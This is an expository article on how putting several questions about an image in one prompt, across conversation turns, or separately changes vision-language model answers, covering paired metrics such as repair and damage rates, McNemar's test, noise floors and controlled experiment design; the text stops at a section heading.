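# Single-round and multi-round questioning in visual evaluations: how the way of asking changes a model's answers

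## How questions about an image are put to a model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. To measure how well it reads pictures, evaluators show it an image, ask questions whose answers they already know, and count the correct replies. Most images support more than one question. An evaluator can put all the questions in one prompt, spread them over several turns of one conversation, or start a new conversation for each.

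Evaluators often put all their questions about an image in one prompt for convenience, since one prompt with sixteen questions costs less to run than sixteen prompts that each include the image, but this choice also changes the answers. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on up to sixteen questions about each photograph, asked both one at a time and all together. Depending on the model, the effect of asking all the questions together ranged from lowering accuracy by 12.0 percentage points to raising it by 6.3. These differences come from how the models read a prompt and write a reply.

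### Tokens, prefill and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and an image must be converted to the same form before the model can use it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, from a family of open-weight models that appears throughout this research. A vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a numerical description of each. A small network called the merger then compresses each two-by-two block of descriptions into one visual token, which is passed to the language model.

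By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a model that uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels turns a photograph of 896 by 896 pixels into 896 × 896 / (16 × 16 × 4) = 784 visual tokens. The same photograph takes 1,024 tokens in the older Qwen2.5-VL, which uses smaller patches, and only 256 in Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Anthropic counts one token for every square of 28 by 28 pixels and shrinks any image that would exceed 1,568 or 4,784 tokens, depending on the model. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. A short question, by contrast, takes perhaps ten tokens.

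*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the visual tokens from an encoded image enter the language model's input like any other tokens. The model then works in two phases. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains that during prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, stores the result for every token, and produces the first token of its reply. During decoding, it produces the rest one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input for the next until it produces a special end token. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) also describes this loop.

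Attention is the operation that lets the calculation for one token take in information from other tokens, in proportions that the model computes afresh each time. In most current vision-language models attention is causal: a token can draw on the tokens before it and never on those after it. If x₁, x₂, … is the full sequence of image, prompt and reply, the model picks each token of the reply from a probability distribution P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Whatever stands earlier in the sequence can affect the answer, and nothing else can. (There are exceptions on the input side. T5Gemma 2, for instance, reads its input with an encoder whose attention runs in both directions.)

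If the image comes first, as it usually does, the model encodes it before reaching any question, and no later question can change that encoding. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, checked this on Qwen3-VL-8B by comparing the internal state of each image patch with its state when the model was given only the image. When the question came after the image, the patch states were nearly the same, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.91, and the small difference came from the system prompt, the fixed text before the image. A question before the image changed them more, lowering the similarity to 0.86 on average and 0.62 in the most affected patches. So if the photograph comes first and the model answers differently about it after reading some other question, the later tokens have used the same encoding in a different way.

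### Three arrangements for the same questions

An evaluator might ask a model three questions about a photograph of a kitchen: how many cups there are, what is to the left of the knife, and whether the stove is on.

Single-round questioning puts all the questions in one prompt. A round is one prompt together with the model's reply to it, so there is one round here, and the prompt consists of the photograph followed by something like this:

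> Answer each question about the photograph on its own line.
> 1. How many cups are there?
> 2. What lies to the left of the knife?
> 3. Is the stove on?

Multi-round questioning spreads the same questions over successive prompts in one conversation, each sent after the model has replied to the previous one. The first prompt contains the photograph and the question "How many cups are there?" The second adds only "What lies to the left of the knife?", and the third adds only "Is the stove on?" The history consists of the earlier prompts, images and replies that the model can still use. The serving software normally keeps the results from prefill, so the model does not process the photograph again in each round.

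Separate questioning also uses three prompts, but each starts a new conversation and contains only the photograph and one question, so the model can't see the earlier questions or its answers to them.

Because attention runs backwards only, the arrangements differ, as far as the model is concerned, in what stands before each answer:

| Answer about | Single-round | Multi-round | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
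| the cups | photograph, all three questions | photograph, cup question | photograph, cup question |
| the knife | photograph, all three questions, cup answer | photograph, cup question, cup answer, knife question | photograph, knife question |
| the stove | photograph, all three questions, cup answer, knife answer | photograph, cup question, cup answer, knife question, knife answer, stove question | photograph, stove question |

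Two cells in the top row are the same because the first question in a multi-round conversation has the same context as it would if asked separately. If the wording and settings also match, any difference between the two answers about the cup is chance variation between runs. In the bottom row, the single-round and multi-round cells contain the same six items in a different order.

Visual dialogue was an early form of multi-round testing. *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016) collected ten rounds of questions and answers from pairs of crowd workers on each of about 120,000 photographs. A model was then given the photograph, the earlier rounds and the next question, and had to rank 100 candidate answers. *VDialogUE* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) combined this dataset with five later ones in a single benchmark.

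### What changes along with the arrangement

Moving the kitchen questions from one arrangement to another changes at least five things at once: which questions the model can use, whether it can also use its own earlier answers, the order of this material, how far apart its parts are, and how much room there is for each answer.

In a single-round prompt, the stove question can affect the answer about the cups even though it comes later in the list. Guo, Huang and colleagues explain that during prefill, the model processes the cup question without access to the questions after it, but it writes the cup answer only after reading them all. In a conversation, earlier rounds can affect later ones, but not the reverse. Influence between questions is not always harmful, since reading one question about a scene can help the model find what the next one is about.

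Earlier answers are present in both single-round and multi-round questioning. If the model counts three cups where there are four, the wrong count stays in the sequence as the model writes everything after it. Some evaluators prevent this. In their multi-round test, Das and colleagues always supplied the human answers as history, so a model's mistake in round two could not carry over into round three. The multi-round test in *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's own replies, including its errors, so mistakes can accumulate.

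Even with one question and one image, the order in which they appear can affect a model's accuracy. Abhinandan and colleagues kept the content of the prompt fixed and moved only the question. On NaturalBench, a set of visual questions scored in groups that count as correct only if every answer is right, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.1% of groups right with the question after the image and 27.0% with the question before it. Four of the five models they tested were less accurate with the question first, while Gemma-3-27B scored about the same in both orders.

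They attribute the loss to distance, because hundreds of image tokens separate the question from the answer when the question comes first. To test this, they blocked the answer's direct attention to the question on 250 yes/no items. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the question was next to the answer but did not fall when it came before the image, so the model was hardly using direct attention to the question in that position.

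The three arrangements differ in how far each question is from its answer and from the image. Suppose there are K questions and the image comes first. In a single-round prompt, K − 1 other items always separate a question from its answer, namely the questions after it and the answers before its own. That is two items in the kitchen example and fifteen in a prompt with sixteen questions. In a conversation, each answer directly follows its question, but by round k, k − 1 earlier questions and k − 1 earlier answers separate the question from the image. Asking each question separately keeps both distances as short as possible. How much a given gap matters will depend on the length of the items, and a model that explains each answer puts more text between the photograph and later questions than one that answers briefly.

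The instructions partly determine how much room each answer gets. A single-round prompt usually needs a format that keeps the answers apart, and that format tends to make them short. Guo, Huang and colleagues asked for one numbered line per question and no explanation. They kept this format when they asked a question alone, as item 1 of a list of one, so that it would not differ between the two conditions. Many evaluations do not control for format in this way. A cap on the length of the reply has a similar effect, because all three kitchen answers must share it in a single round, whereas each gets the full allowance in the other arrangements. Any reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is likewise shared among the questions in a single round. Guo, Huang and colleagues switched this reasoning off.

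The wording of a question can also change without the evaluator intending it. Follow-up questions in a conversation depend on what came before, often through pronouns. In the data of Das and colleagues, 38% of the questions, 19% of the answers and 98% of the dialogues contain at least one pronoun. "Is it on?" is clear after a question about the stove but not on its own. An evaluator who wants to ask it separately has to rewrite it, so the single-round and multi-round versions no longer contain the same question.

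The other is the image, because some serving systems answer faster by discarding visual tokens that seem irrelevant to the current question. In *Raincheck*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks about the colour of a basketball and then about the number on a player's back, whose tokens the system may already have discarded. They applied a method that keeps 30% of the visual tokens to the first two questions of 48 dialogues. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the tokens kept for the first question left out, on average, 19% of those the method would have picked for the second. On a system of this kind, the model answers a later question from a poorer image than it would if the question were asked by itself.

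### Why two scores are hard to compare

Suppose a model answers 74% of questions correctly when an evaluator asks them separately and 70% when the evaluator asks them together in single-round prompts. The other questions might have distracted the model, an early mistake might have affected later answers, the answers might have been too far from their questions, or the format might have left no room to count objects carefully. The four-point drop could also be a net effect, if the single-round prompts corrected some wrong answers but made more right ones wrong. Equal scores would be no easier to interpret, because a model can change many of its answers and still get the same total.

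Isolating the effect of how a question is asked requires changing one thing at a time, which is harder than it might seem. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, use pictures of numbered blocks on a table, with a partition that hides one block from a figure on the far side. Their basic prompt asks which blocks the figure can see and then which block the model will move at the figure's request. Other versions delete the first question, replace it with a question about the number of blocks, put it after the request, or move it to a separate round. The rest of the prompt stays identical to the byte. But deleting the question also means deleting its slot in the reply format, so even the smallest possible edit changes both the questions and the shape of the answer.

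Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, separate the effect of what the model receives from the effect of when it receives it. They cut a question into fragments, or a picture into layers, and deliver the pieces together in one prompt or one per round. If accuracy already drops when the pieces arrive together, the conversation cannot have caused that part of the loss. Likewise, in the kitchen example, an evaluator can test whether a wrong count of the cups affects the answer about the stove by running the three-round conversation twice and changing only the number in the first reply.

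### What "single-turn" means

Published comparisons also differ in what they mean by "single-turn". Sun and colleagues use it to mean that the model gets one complete question directly, together with the image, video or sound it concerns. Teja and colleagues use it to mean that all the pieces of a task arrive in one prompt, however many there are. The first usage corresponds to separate questioning and the second to single-round questioning. The baseline for a finding that models do worse in "multi-turn" than in "single-turn" tests could therefore be either of these, and the two can give different scores.

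"Turn" is also ambiguous, because some authors count each message as a turn and others count a prompt and its reply as one. A visual dialogue of twenty messages has ten rounds. The terms single-round, multi-round and separate questioning avoid both problems. Guo, Huang and colleagues call single-round questioning "co-asking" and separate questioning the "single-question" condition.

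## Measuring whether two ways of asking give the same answers

An evaluator who asks the same questions in two arrangements gets two answers to each question. Comparing only the two accuracy scores ignores how the answers are paired, which loses most of the information about how the arrangements differ.

### Repairs, damage and net change

The simplest paired measure is the agreement rate, the share of questions that get the same answer both times. It needs no answer key, but it also can't separate changes for the better from changes for the worse. To do that, the evaluator picks one arrangement as the baseline (usually separate questioning) and calls its accuracy a. The repair rate r is the share of the baseline's wrong answers that come out right in the other arrangement. The damage rate d is the share of the baseline's right answers that come out wrong. As shares of all questions, repairs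 make up (1 − a)r and damaged answers make up ad, so

> net change = (1 − a)r − ad

Guo, Huang and colleagues report these rates for 22 models on 1,597 questions about 100 photographs, with separate questioning as the baseline and single-round questioning as the alternative. For Qwen3-VL-32B, a = 76.5%, r = 19.3% and d = 6.6%. When asked each question separately, the model gets about 1,222 answers right and 375 wrong. Asking the questions together repairs 0.193 × 375 ≈ 72 answers and damages 0.066 × 1,222 ≈ 81. Accuracy falls by only about half a percentage point, but 153 answers, nearly one in ten, switch between right and wrong.

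The figures for InternVL3-8B are 62.5%, 16.8% and 29.2%. Its repair rate is close to Qwen's, but damage is far more common, and the model loses 12 points.

| | Qwen3-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 1,141 | 707 |
| Wrong, then right (repaired) | 72 | 101 |
| Right, then wrong (damaged) | 81 | 291 |
| Wrong both times | 303 | 498 |
| Same grade both times | 90.4% | 75.5% |
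| Net change in points | −0.6 | −11.9 |

(These counts come from rounded percentages, so they may be off by one or two.)

Neither the repair rate nor the damage rate counts a change from one wrong answer to another, such as when a picture shows four cups and the model counts three in one arrangement and five in the other. Qwen3-VL-32B was wrong both times on 303 questions, and the grades don't show how often it gave the same wrong answer, so its agreement rate could be anywhere from 71.4% to 90.4%. Only yes/no questions avoid this problem, because they have just one wrong answer.

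The two rates are also easy to misread because they have different denominators. This model has a repair rate of 19.3% and a damage rate of only 6.6%, but more of its answers were damaged than repaired. If equal numbers of answers switched each way, r would be a/(1 − a) times as large as d, which is 3.3 times for this model, but the actual ratio is 2.9. A high repair rate is therefore weak evidence that an arrangement helps, and a strong model will tend to have a low damage rate because its damaged answers are divided by a large number of right answers.

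High accuracy also guarantees high agreement, because two arrangements that each score 95% can give different grades on at most 10% of questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that 0 is the level expected from two unrelated sets of grades with the same accuracies, and 1 is perfect agreement. From the counts above, kappa is about 0.74 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.51 for InternVL3-8B.

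### Testing the difference

McNemar's test asks whether a net change could be chance, and it uses only the questions whose grade changed. If the arrangement had no effect on accuracy, each change would be as likely to be a repair as damage, like a coin toss. With R repairs and D damaged answers, the test statistic is

> (R − D)² / (R + D)

and chance alone pushes it above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-32B it is (72 − 81)² / 153 ≈ 0.5 (p ≈ 0.47), which is no evidence of a net effect. For InternVL3-8B it is (101 − 291)² / 392 ≈ 92, which is far beyond chance.

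The first result doesn't show that the two arrangements are equivalent for Qwen3-VL-32B, because the 95% interval for its net change runs from about −2.1 to +1.0 points. The test also doesn't measure how many answers changed, so a model with 700 repairs and 700 damaged answers would get a statistic of zero.

McNemar's test treats the 1,597 questions as independent, but the 16 questions about each photograph share an image and, in a single-round prompt, a reply. A model that misreads the scene or skips a number in its list of answers can get several of them wrong at once. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per image and ρ is the correlation between changes on the same image. With m = 16, even a modest ρ of 0.1 gives a factor of 2.5, which widens the interval for Qwen3-VL-32B to about −3.0 to +1.8 points. InternVL3-8B's loss remains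 significant at any value of ρ. Even at ρ = 1, when the data amount to only 100 independent observations, the statistic is 92 / 16 ≈ 5.8.

Two methods avoid the need to guess ρ. Teja and colleagues use a bootstrap over scenes. They draw scenes at random with replacement, keep all of each scene's questions, recompute the difference, and repeat this many times to see how much the difference varies. Guo, Ren and colleagues use a regression method that treats all replies about one scene as a cluster. Either method is better than a plain McNemar test when there are several questions per image.

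### The noise floor

Some answers change even when the evaluator reruns the same prompt. The rate of these changes is the noise floor, and only changes beyond that rate can count as an effect of the way of asking.

The largest source is usually sampling. Most systems choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, with a temperature setting that controls how far they stray from the likeliest one. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, two runs will get different grades 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. At a 50% chance they differ half the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, removes this source, and Guo, Huang and colleagues used it. (Small differences can remain, because rounding in the calculations may depend on what else the hardware is processing.)

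Evaluators often report the spread of accuracy over repeated runs. In Teja and colleagues' 300-question study, the standard deviation over three runs is mostly 1 to 3 points when models get the complete question and image. This spread helps in judging a net change but shows little about individual answers, because repairs and damage cancel between two identical runs just as they do between two arrangements. The evaluator has to run the baseline twice and count both the repairs and the damaged answers. If a model had 50 of each between baseline runs, and a new arrangement produced 72 repairs and 81 damaged answers, most of those changes would be noise.

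Runs made at different times can also differ by more than sampling error explains. Guo, Ren and colleagues sent the same prompt in several batches, where a batch is a set of conditions sampled together. For gpt-6-sol, the share of replies choosing one particular block differed by up to 8.1 percentage points between batches. With 800 replies per condition, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 2.5 points if the replies are independent. The 8.1-point gap is the largest among several models and batches, so selection explains some of it, but it is bigger than many effects that evaluators want to measure. To address this, they included the basic prompt in every batch, sent the conditions in random order, and compared conditions only within a batch. An evaluator who tests separate questioning in March and single-round questioning in May can't rule out that a difference in the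 answers comes from the timing.

Grading adds further noise, because free-form answers often need a language model as judge, and these models favour their own answers. Teja and colleagues had eleven open-weight models grade their own and one another's conversations, then estimated how much each model favoured itself after allowing for how good its answers were and how lenient it was as a judge. Every model favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. When the same judge grades the same model in two arrangements, this bias would cancel if it were constant, but not if one arrangement produced longer or vaguer answers that left more to the judge's discretion.

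They therefore took a majority vote of all eleven judges, which matched human graders on 96.0% of 400 conversations, against 92.5% for the best single judge. But if a judge made independent errors on 4% of answers in each arrangement, about 8% of questions would falsely appear to change between right and wrong, nearly as many as the 153 changes for Qwen3-VL-32B. Real grading errors are less independent, since identical answers usually get identical grades. Guo, Huang and colleagues reduce the problem by matching answers to the key with fixed rules and sending only the unresolved ones to a judge.

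### How much rewording alone changes

Changing the arrangement always changes the text of the prompt, which can alter answers by itself. An effect of arrangement is more interesting if it is larger than the effect of a rewording that keeps the meaning.

The largest reported effects of wording come from *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025), which tested 61 prompts on ten models and three sets of multiple-choice questions about images and video. Accuracy changed by up to 15% for some prompts and models, while repeated runs of the open-weight models on one of these sets had a standard deviation below 0.3 points. But many of the prompts do more than change the wording. One tells the model to act as a careless student, and another suggests a 25% chance that option A is correct. Instructions like these are likely to affect accuracy. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5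 Pro, are also old now.

Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested changes closer to real paraphrase in *PARC*. They used a language model to turn each question into an instruction, a shorter question or a longer one, and separated these changes from ones that reverse the meaning, such as adding "not". The supplement gives averages over 22 models and seven datasets, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy was 0.49 with the original wording, 0.46 with instructions, 0.45 with shorter questions and 0.42 with longer ones. On a two-option question, the drop from 0.49 to 0.42 is about 3.5 percentage points. Consistency with the answers to the original wording was lower than these small losses might suggest, at 0.78 for instructions, 0.73 for shorter questions and 0.63 for longer ones. These models also date from 2023 and 2024.

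*DSV-Mem* (Zhong, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) tests memory for charts, tables and other documents that change over a long conversation. Rewording each of its 1,000 questions three ways moved the overall score of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a more recent model, only from 39.6% to 40.0%, well within the variation between runs. Changing the instructions had a larger effect on some models. A prompt to reason step by step raised Kimi K3's score from 24.3% to 36.2%, though the second figure comes from a single run, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gained only 1.2 points.

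The *DSV-Mem* result doesn't establish that newer models are no longer sensitive to wording. It covers one model on one hard benchmark and reports totals, which could stay the same while many answers change. An evaluator who wants to compare the effects of arrangement and wording should also reword the questions for the same model and count how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong.

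### Flips behind a flat total

An experiment on text questions shows most clearly how much individual answers can change while the total score stays the same. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. The words carry no information about the question, so ideally the answers should not change.

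They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it (twice after each of ten different texts). For each question, they took the difference between the two shares of correct answers. The average of these differences is the net change, and the average of their absolute values is a measure they call instability, which counts gains and losses alike. They also report the average loss among the worst-affected 10% of questions.

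Both measures would be positive even if the extra text had no effect, because 20 samples give only a rough estimate and the worst 10% will always partly reflect chance. To correct for this, the authors repeatedly drew from the answers without extra text, treated some draws as if they came from the other condition, and computed the same measures. They subtracted the result, called the noise floor, from the original measures.

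On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the text changed gpt-4.1's accuracy by 0.0 points, but instability was 4.3 points and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 19.7 points on average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral-Large-3's accuracy fell by 3.0 points and the worst-affected tenth lost 53.2. The highest instability across all eight models and four benchmarks was 13.6 points. If anything, this understates the changes, because the authors average over the ten texts before taking absolute values, so a question that one text helps and another hurts can look stable.

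The affected questions differed almost completely between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so an evaluator can't find the affected questions by inspecting the benchmark. Changes tended to be larger on questions where a model's answer was already uncertain (a correlation of 0.21), but their direction wasn't predictable.

These tests involved no images, but one condition resembled multi-round questioning. When the authors replaced the made-up words with 20 earlier turns in which gpt-5.4 answered other questions, instability was higher on both datasets than with any other kind of extra text they tried. They suggest this is because the history looks so much like the task. Letting the model reason before answering helped. For gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4.

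### Flips as small shifts in a margin

Irrelevant text helps on some questions and hurts on others, possibly because it shifts the model's preference a little on every question but changes the answer only when the choice was already close.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, test this on yes/no questions about images. They define the margin m as the logarithm of the model's probability for "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "no". A positive margin means the model answers yes, and a margin near zero means it could easily go the other way. Then they add an unrelated passage from Wikipedia and measure the margin again. The new margin m′ is close to a straight-line function of the old one:

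> m′ ≈ s·m + t

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, s = 0.55 and t = −1.05, and the line accounts for 90% of the variation. The slope shrinks every margin by almost half, and the offset shifts them all towards "no". The model still answers "yes" only if its original margin was above 1.05 / 0.55 ≈ 1.9, a probability of about 87%. A "yes" with a probability of 80% starts with a margin of 1.39 and ends at −0.29, so it becomes a "no".

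A one-way push can therefore leave accuracy nearly unchanged. Changing a "yes" to a "no" makes the answer wrong if the object is present and right if it is absent, so the two effects nearly cancel when they are about equally common. On AMBER, another of the four benchmarks, InternVL3-8B gained only 0.5 points although 5.6% of its answers flipped. Flips were most common where the original margin was small, as expected from this account.

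The paper also offers an explanation for the straight line. A model's shares of attention to different tokens add up to one, so extra text takes some of the share that the image and question had. If the model's preference depends roughly linearly on what it attends to, the new margin is a weighted average of the old margin and the preference the extra text produces by itself. This first-order argument assumes the model scores the original tokens as before, and it is best read as explaining the average pattern rather than single answers.

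Some models' answers depended heavily on how the passage was introduced. Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers on the MME benchmark when the passage simply followed the question, and 42.0% when a line introduced the passage as a caption possibly related to the image. The four models in the study are small and fairly old, but the straight-line pattern also appeared with a mismatched dialogue history, where it explained 75% to 85% of the variation.

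The margins that Guo, Huang and colleagues measured are partly consistent with this. For 1,046 questions with a fixed set of possible answers, they calculated the margin as the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. When the questions were asked separately, the average margin was 6.22 for Qwen3-VL-32B and only 1.75 for InternVL3-8B, which fits with InternVL3-8B changing many more of its answers. When the questions were asked together, the averages fell to 5.45 and 0.54. But Qwen3-VL-8B's average margin rose slightly, from 3.41 to 3.45, even though the model got less accurate. The average doesn't show how many questions had small margins, so an evaluator needs the margin of each question to predict which answers will change.

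### Scores that require several correct answers

Another way to handle unstable answers is to give credit only when a model is right several times. Two benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 did this differently.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *MMBench*, introduced a rule called CircularEval for multiple-choice questions about images. The evaluator asks a four-option question four times, moving the options one place along each time, and counts the question as correct only if the model picks the right option every time. In their example, a model asked how many apples are in a picture picks the right number in three orders and the wrong one in the other, so it fails the question. A model that guesses at random among four options gets a question right 25% of the time when asked once, but only 0.4% of the time under CircularEval. The rule also catches models that favour a particular letter.

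*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead links different questions. It adds two questions to each of 2,138 from older benchmarks, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge needed to answer. The main score, Genuine Accuracy, gives credit only if all three answers are right. On the part taken from MMMU, a set of college-level questions, GPT-4o scored 54.85% on the original questions and 25.08% on Genuine Accuracy. GPT-4o without the image fell further, from 46.09% to 8.71%, which suggests that many of its correct answers to the original questions were guesses.

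A large drop in score when all three answers in a set must be right doesn't always mean the model is inconsistent. A model that gets 80% of questions right, with errors spread at random, will get all three right only 51% of the time. The score may also depend on whether the evaluator asks the three questions together or separately, since an answer about what the image shows can influence the next one.

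The scores in both papers are now of historical interest because the models are several generations old, but later work still uses the papers' materials and scoring idea. *PARC* built one of its seven datasets from MMBench questions in 2025, and the NaturalBench scores that Abhinandan and colleagues reported in 2026 also count only complete groups of right answers. Applying the same rule to arrangements means counting a question only if the model is right both times. On the counts above, this gives 71.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 44.3% for InternVL3-8B, and widens the gap between them from 14 points to 27.

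### Varying rounds, history and length separately

None of these measures identifies the cause of a difference. To find the cause, the evaluator has to vary the possible causes independently. The three most important are the number of rounds, the history the model can see, and the length limit on its answer.

In the kitchen example, the question about the stove comes after the questions about the cups and the knife. In ordinary testing, adding rounds always adds history, so the two effects have to be separated. A tester can put a transcript of the earlier questions and answers into a single prompt, so that the model gets the history in one round. The tester can also keep the earlier rounds but fill them with unrelated text of the same length, which removes the relevant history. Combining one round or several, real history or filler, and a one-word limit or none gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions,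 and a few extra ones are worth adding.

| Comparison for the stove question | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| Filler in one prompt, or the same filler over several rounds | Division into rounds |
| Filler, or the cup and knife questions with their answers, both in one prompt | Content of the history |
| The cup and knife exchanges in one prompt, or over several rounds | Division into rounds when the history is relevant |
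| One-word limit, or no limit, with everything else the same | Length limit |
| *Extra:* the question alone, or after filler in one prompt | Additional text of any kind |
| *Extra:* the model's own earlier answers, or correct ones in their place | The model's earlier mistakes |
| *Extra:* the transcript, or an ordinary single-round prompt | Reading all the questions before answering any |

The last comparison is less clean than the others, because an ordinary single-round prompt also changes the order of the questions and answers.

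The image should stay at the start and the stove question should keep the same wording in every condition. The evaluator should save one set of earlier answers, use it in every condition with the model's own history, and apply the length limit only to the last answer. If the limit also applied to the earlier answers, lifting it would make the history longer, and the evaluator again couldn't separate the two causes.

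The full set of eight conditions also shows whether the causes interact. Suppose real history lowers accuracy by six points under a one-word limit and by one point without it. Then most of the loss depends on the limit, and an evaluator who tested only one-word answers would have wrongly attributed all of it to the history.

Every batch should include the baseline twice, to measure the noise floor, and one reworded version of it. The number of questions needed depends mainly on how many answers change. If 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, an evaluator needs about 2,000 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a net change of two percentage points in accuracy. With sixteen questions per image and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between questions about the same image, the evaluator needs about 5,000.

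## Several questions in one prompt

Before 2026, the published comparisons of separate and single-round questioning seemed to contradict each other. Most models recognised fewer objects in photographs when asked about several in one prompt, but models read more fields correctly on receipts and forms when asked for all of them in one prompt.

### Five objects in one photograph

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called ROPE. Each image has five objects in numbered red boxes, and the model has to pick a class for each from a list of 50. In one version of the test, the model gets a separate prompt for each object. In the other, it gets a single prompt that covers all five and prescribes the format of the reply.

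The table gives the percentage of objects that some of the models named correctly when the five objects were chosen at random. "Seen" images come from the training portions of two public datasets, and "unseen" images come from the portions held back. However, nobody outside the companies knows exactly which images the commercial models trained on.

| Model | Seen, together | Seen, alone | Unseen, together | Unseen, alone |
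|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B | 31.5 | 43.1 | 27.6 | 42.7 |
| LLaVA-34B | 40.0 | 55.1 | 29.3 | 51.7 |
| CogVLM-C | 12.9 | 30.2 | 15.6 | 30.6 |
| MiniCPM-V | 34.8 | 27.4 | 33.0 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4V | 53.8 | 55.9 | 45.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 63.5 |

The paper's main finding is that models make more errors with several objects than with one. The LLaVA and CogVLM models in the table fit this pattern, losing about 12 to 22 points. But GPT-4o, the most accurate model when asked about all five objects, gained more than ten points on seen images. It gained slightly more (11.7 points) on seen images where all five objects belonged to different classes, so it wasn't just repeating one easy answer. On unseen images its two scores were nearly equal, and the paper doesn't explain why. Chen and colleagues list GPT-4o as an exception, along with MiniCPM-V and CogVLM-2.

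A wrong answer in the five-object prompt can come from the reply format, from the model's earlier mistakes, or from the task being harder. Two variants of the test help separate these causes. In student forcing, the tester writes the fixed parts of the reply ("obj1:", "obj2:") and the model fills in only the class names, so it can't lose points by breaking the format. Teacher forcing does the same but also replaces the model's earlier answers with correct ones before the model gives the next answer.

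The cause of the loss varies. On seen images, student forcing raised LLaVA-34B from 40.0% to 52.8%, close to the 55.1% it reached when asked about each object alone, so most of its loss came from the format. On unseen images, student forcing did not improve LLaVA-13B's score (27.4%), while teacher forcing raised it to 35.7%, about halfway to its 42.7% for objects asked about alone.

However, teacher forcing also gives the model hints. When all five objects belonged to the same class, the LLaVA models scored above 90% with teacher forcing, far more than most of them did with separate prompts. To test whether the models were copying earlier answers, Chen and colleagues used images with four objects of one class followed by one of another (AAAAB). With correct answers filled in before each object, LLaVA-7B scored 55%, 79%, 99.7% and 100% on the four A objects and 0% on B, which it nearly always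 called A. It named 23% of the same B objects correctly when asked about them alone and 19% when they came first (BAAAA). With its own earlier answers in place of the correct ones, it got 13% right in the last position. A score under teacher forcing is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what a model could do without its earlier mistakes.

### Fields on a receipt

In *Joint Extraction Matters*, Loem and Hosaka (2025) asked three models to read fields such as the tax and the total from scanned documents, using either a separate prompt for each field or one joint prompt for all of them. A person checked the answers. The table shows the percentage of documents on which each model got every field right, first with separate prompts and then with a joint prompt.

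| Documents | Qwen2-VL-2B | Llama-3.2-11B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts (CORDv2) | 77 → 83 | 40 → 71 | 96 → 98 |
| Receipts (SROIE) | 94 → 95 | 81 → 83 | 97 → 98 |
| Forms (FUNSD) | 57 → 71 | 73 → 79 | 79 → 97 |

Many of the errors with separate prompts were mix-ups between similar numbers. On one receipt, the model gave 100,950 as both the service charge and the tax, although the tax was 144,695. On another, it gave the subtotal as both the total and the cash payment. It got all of these right when one prompt asked for every field. The joint prompt made little difference on SROIE, whose fields (company name, address, date and total) are hard to confuse.

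To test whether the relation between fields matters, Loem and Hosaka kept the target field the same and changed which other fields the prompt asked for. They measured the relation with a regression on the training receipts,

> x = c₁y + c₂z + b

where x is the target field and y and z are its companions. The R² of this regression is the share of the variation in x that y and z account for. Subtotal and total predict the tax almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and asking for all three together raised Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy on the tax from 60% to 80% and Qwen2-VL-2B's from 69% to 80%. When the companions were the change and the number of menu types (R² = 0.05), both models lost one point. For the cash payment, closely related companions raised Qwen2-VL-2B from 71% to 86%, and unrelated ones lowered it to 60%.

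Each of these figures is based on 80 to 100 receipts, so a difference of one point is about one receipt, but the contrast between related and unrelated companion questions is large. Part of the gain may come from arithmetic rather than better reading. In some replies to the joint prompt, Llama-3.2-11B calculated the change by subtracting the total from the cash payment. That's useful for processing receipts, but an evaluator testing whether a model can find the change on the page would overestimate that ability.

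### Repair and damage in 22 models

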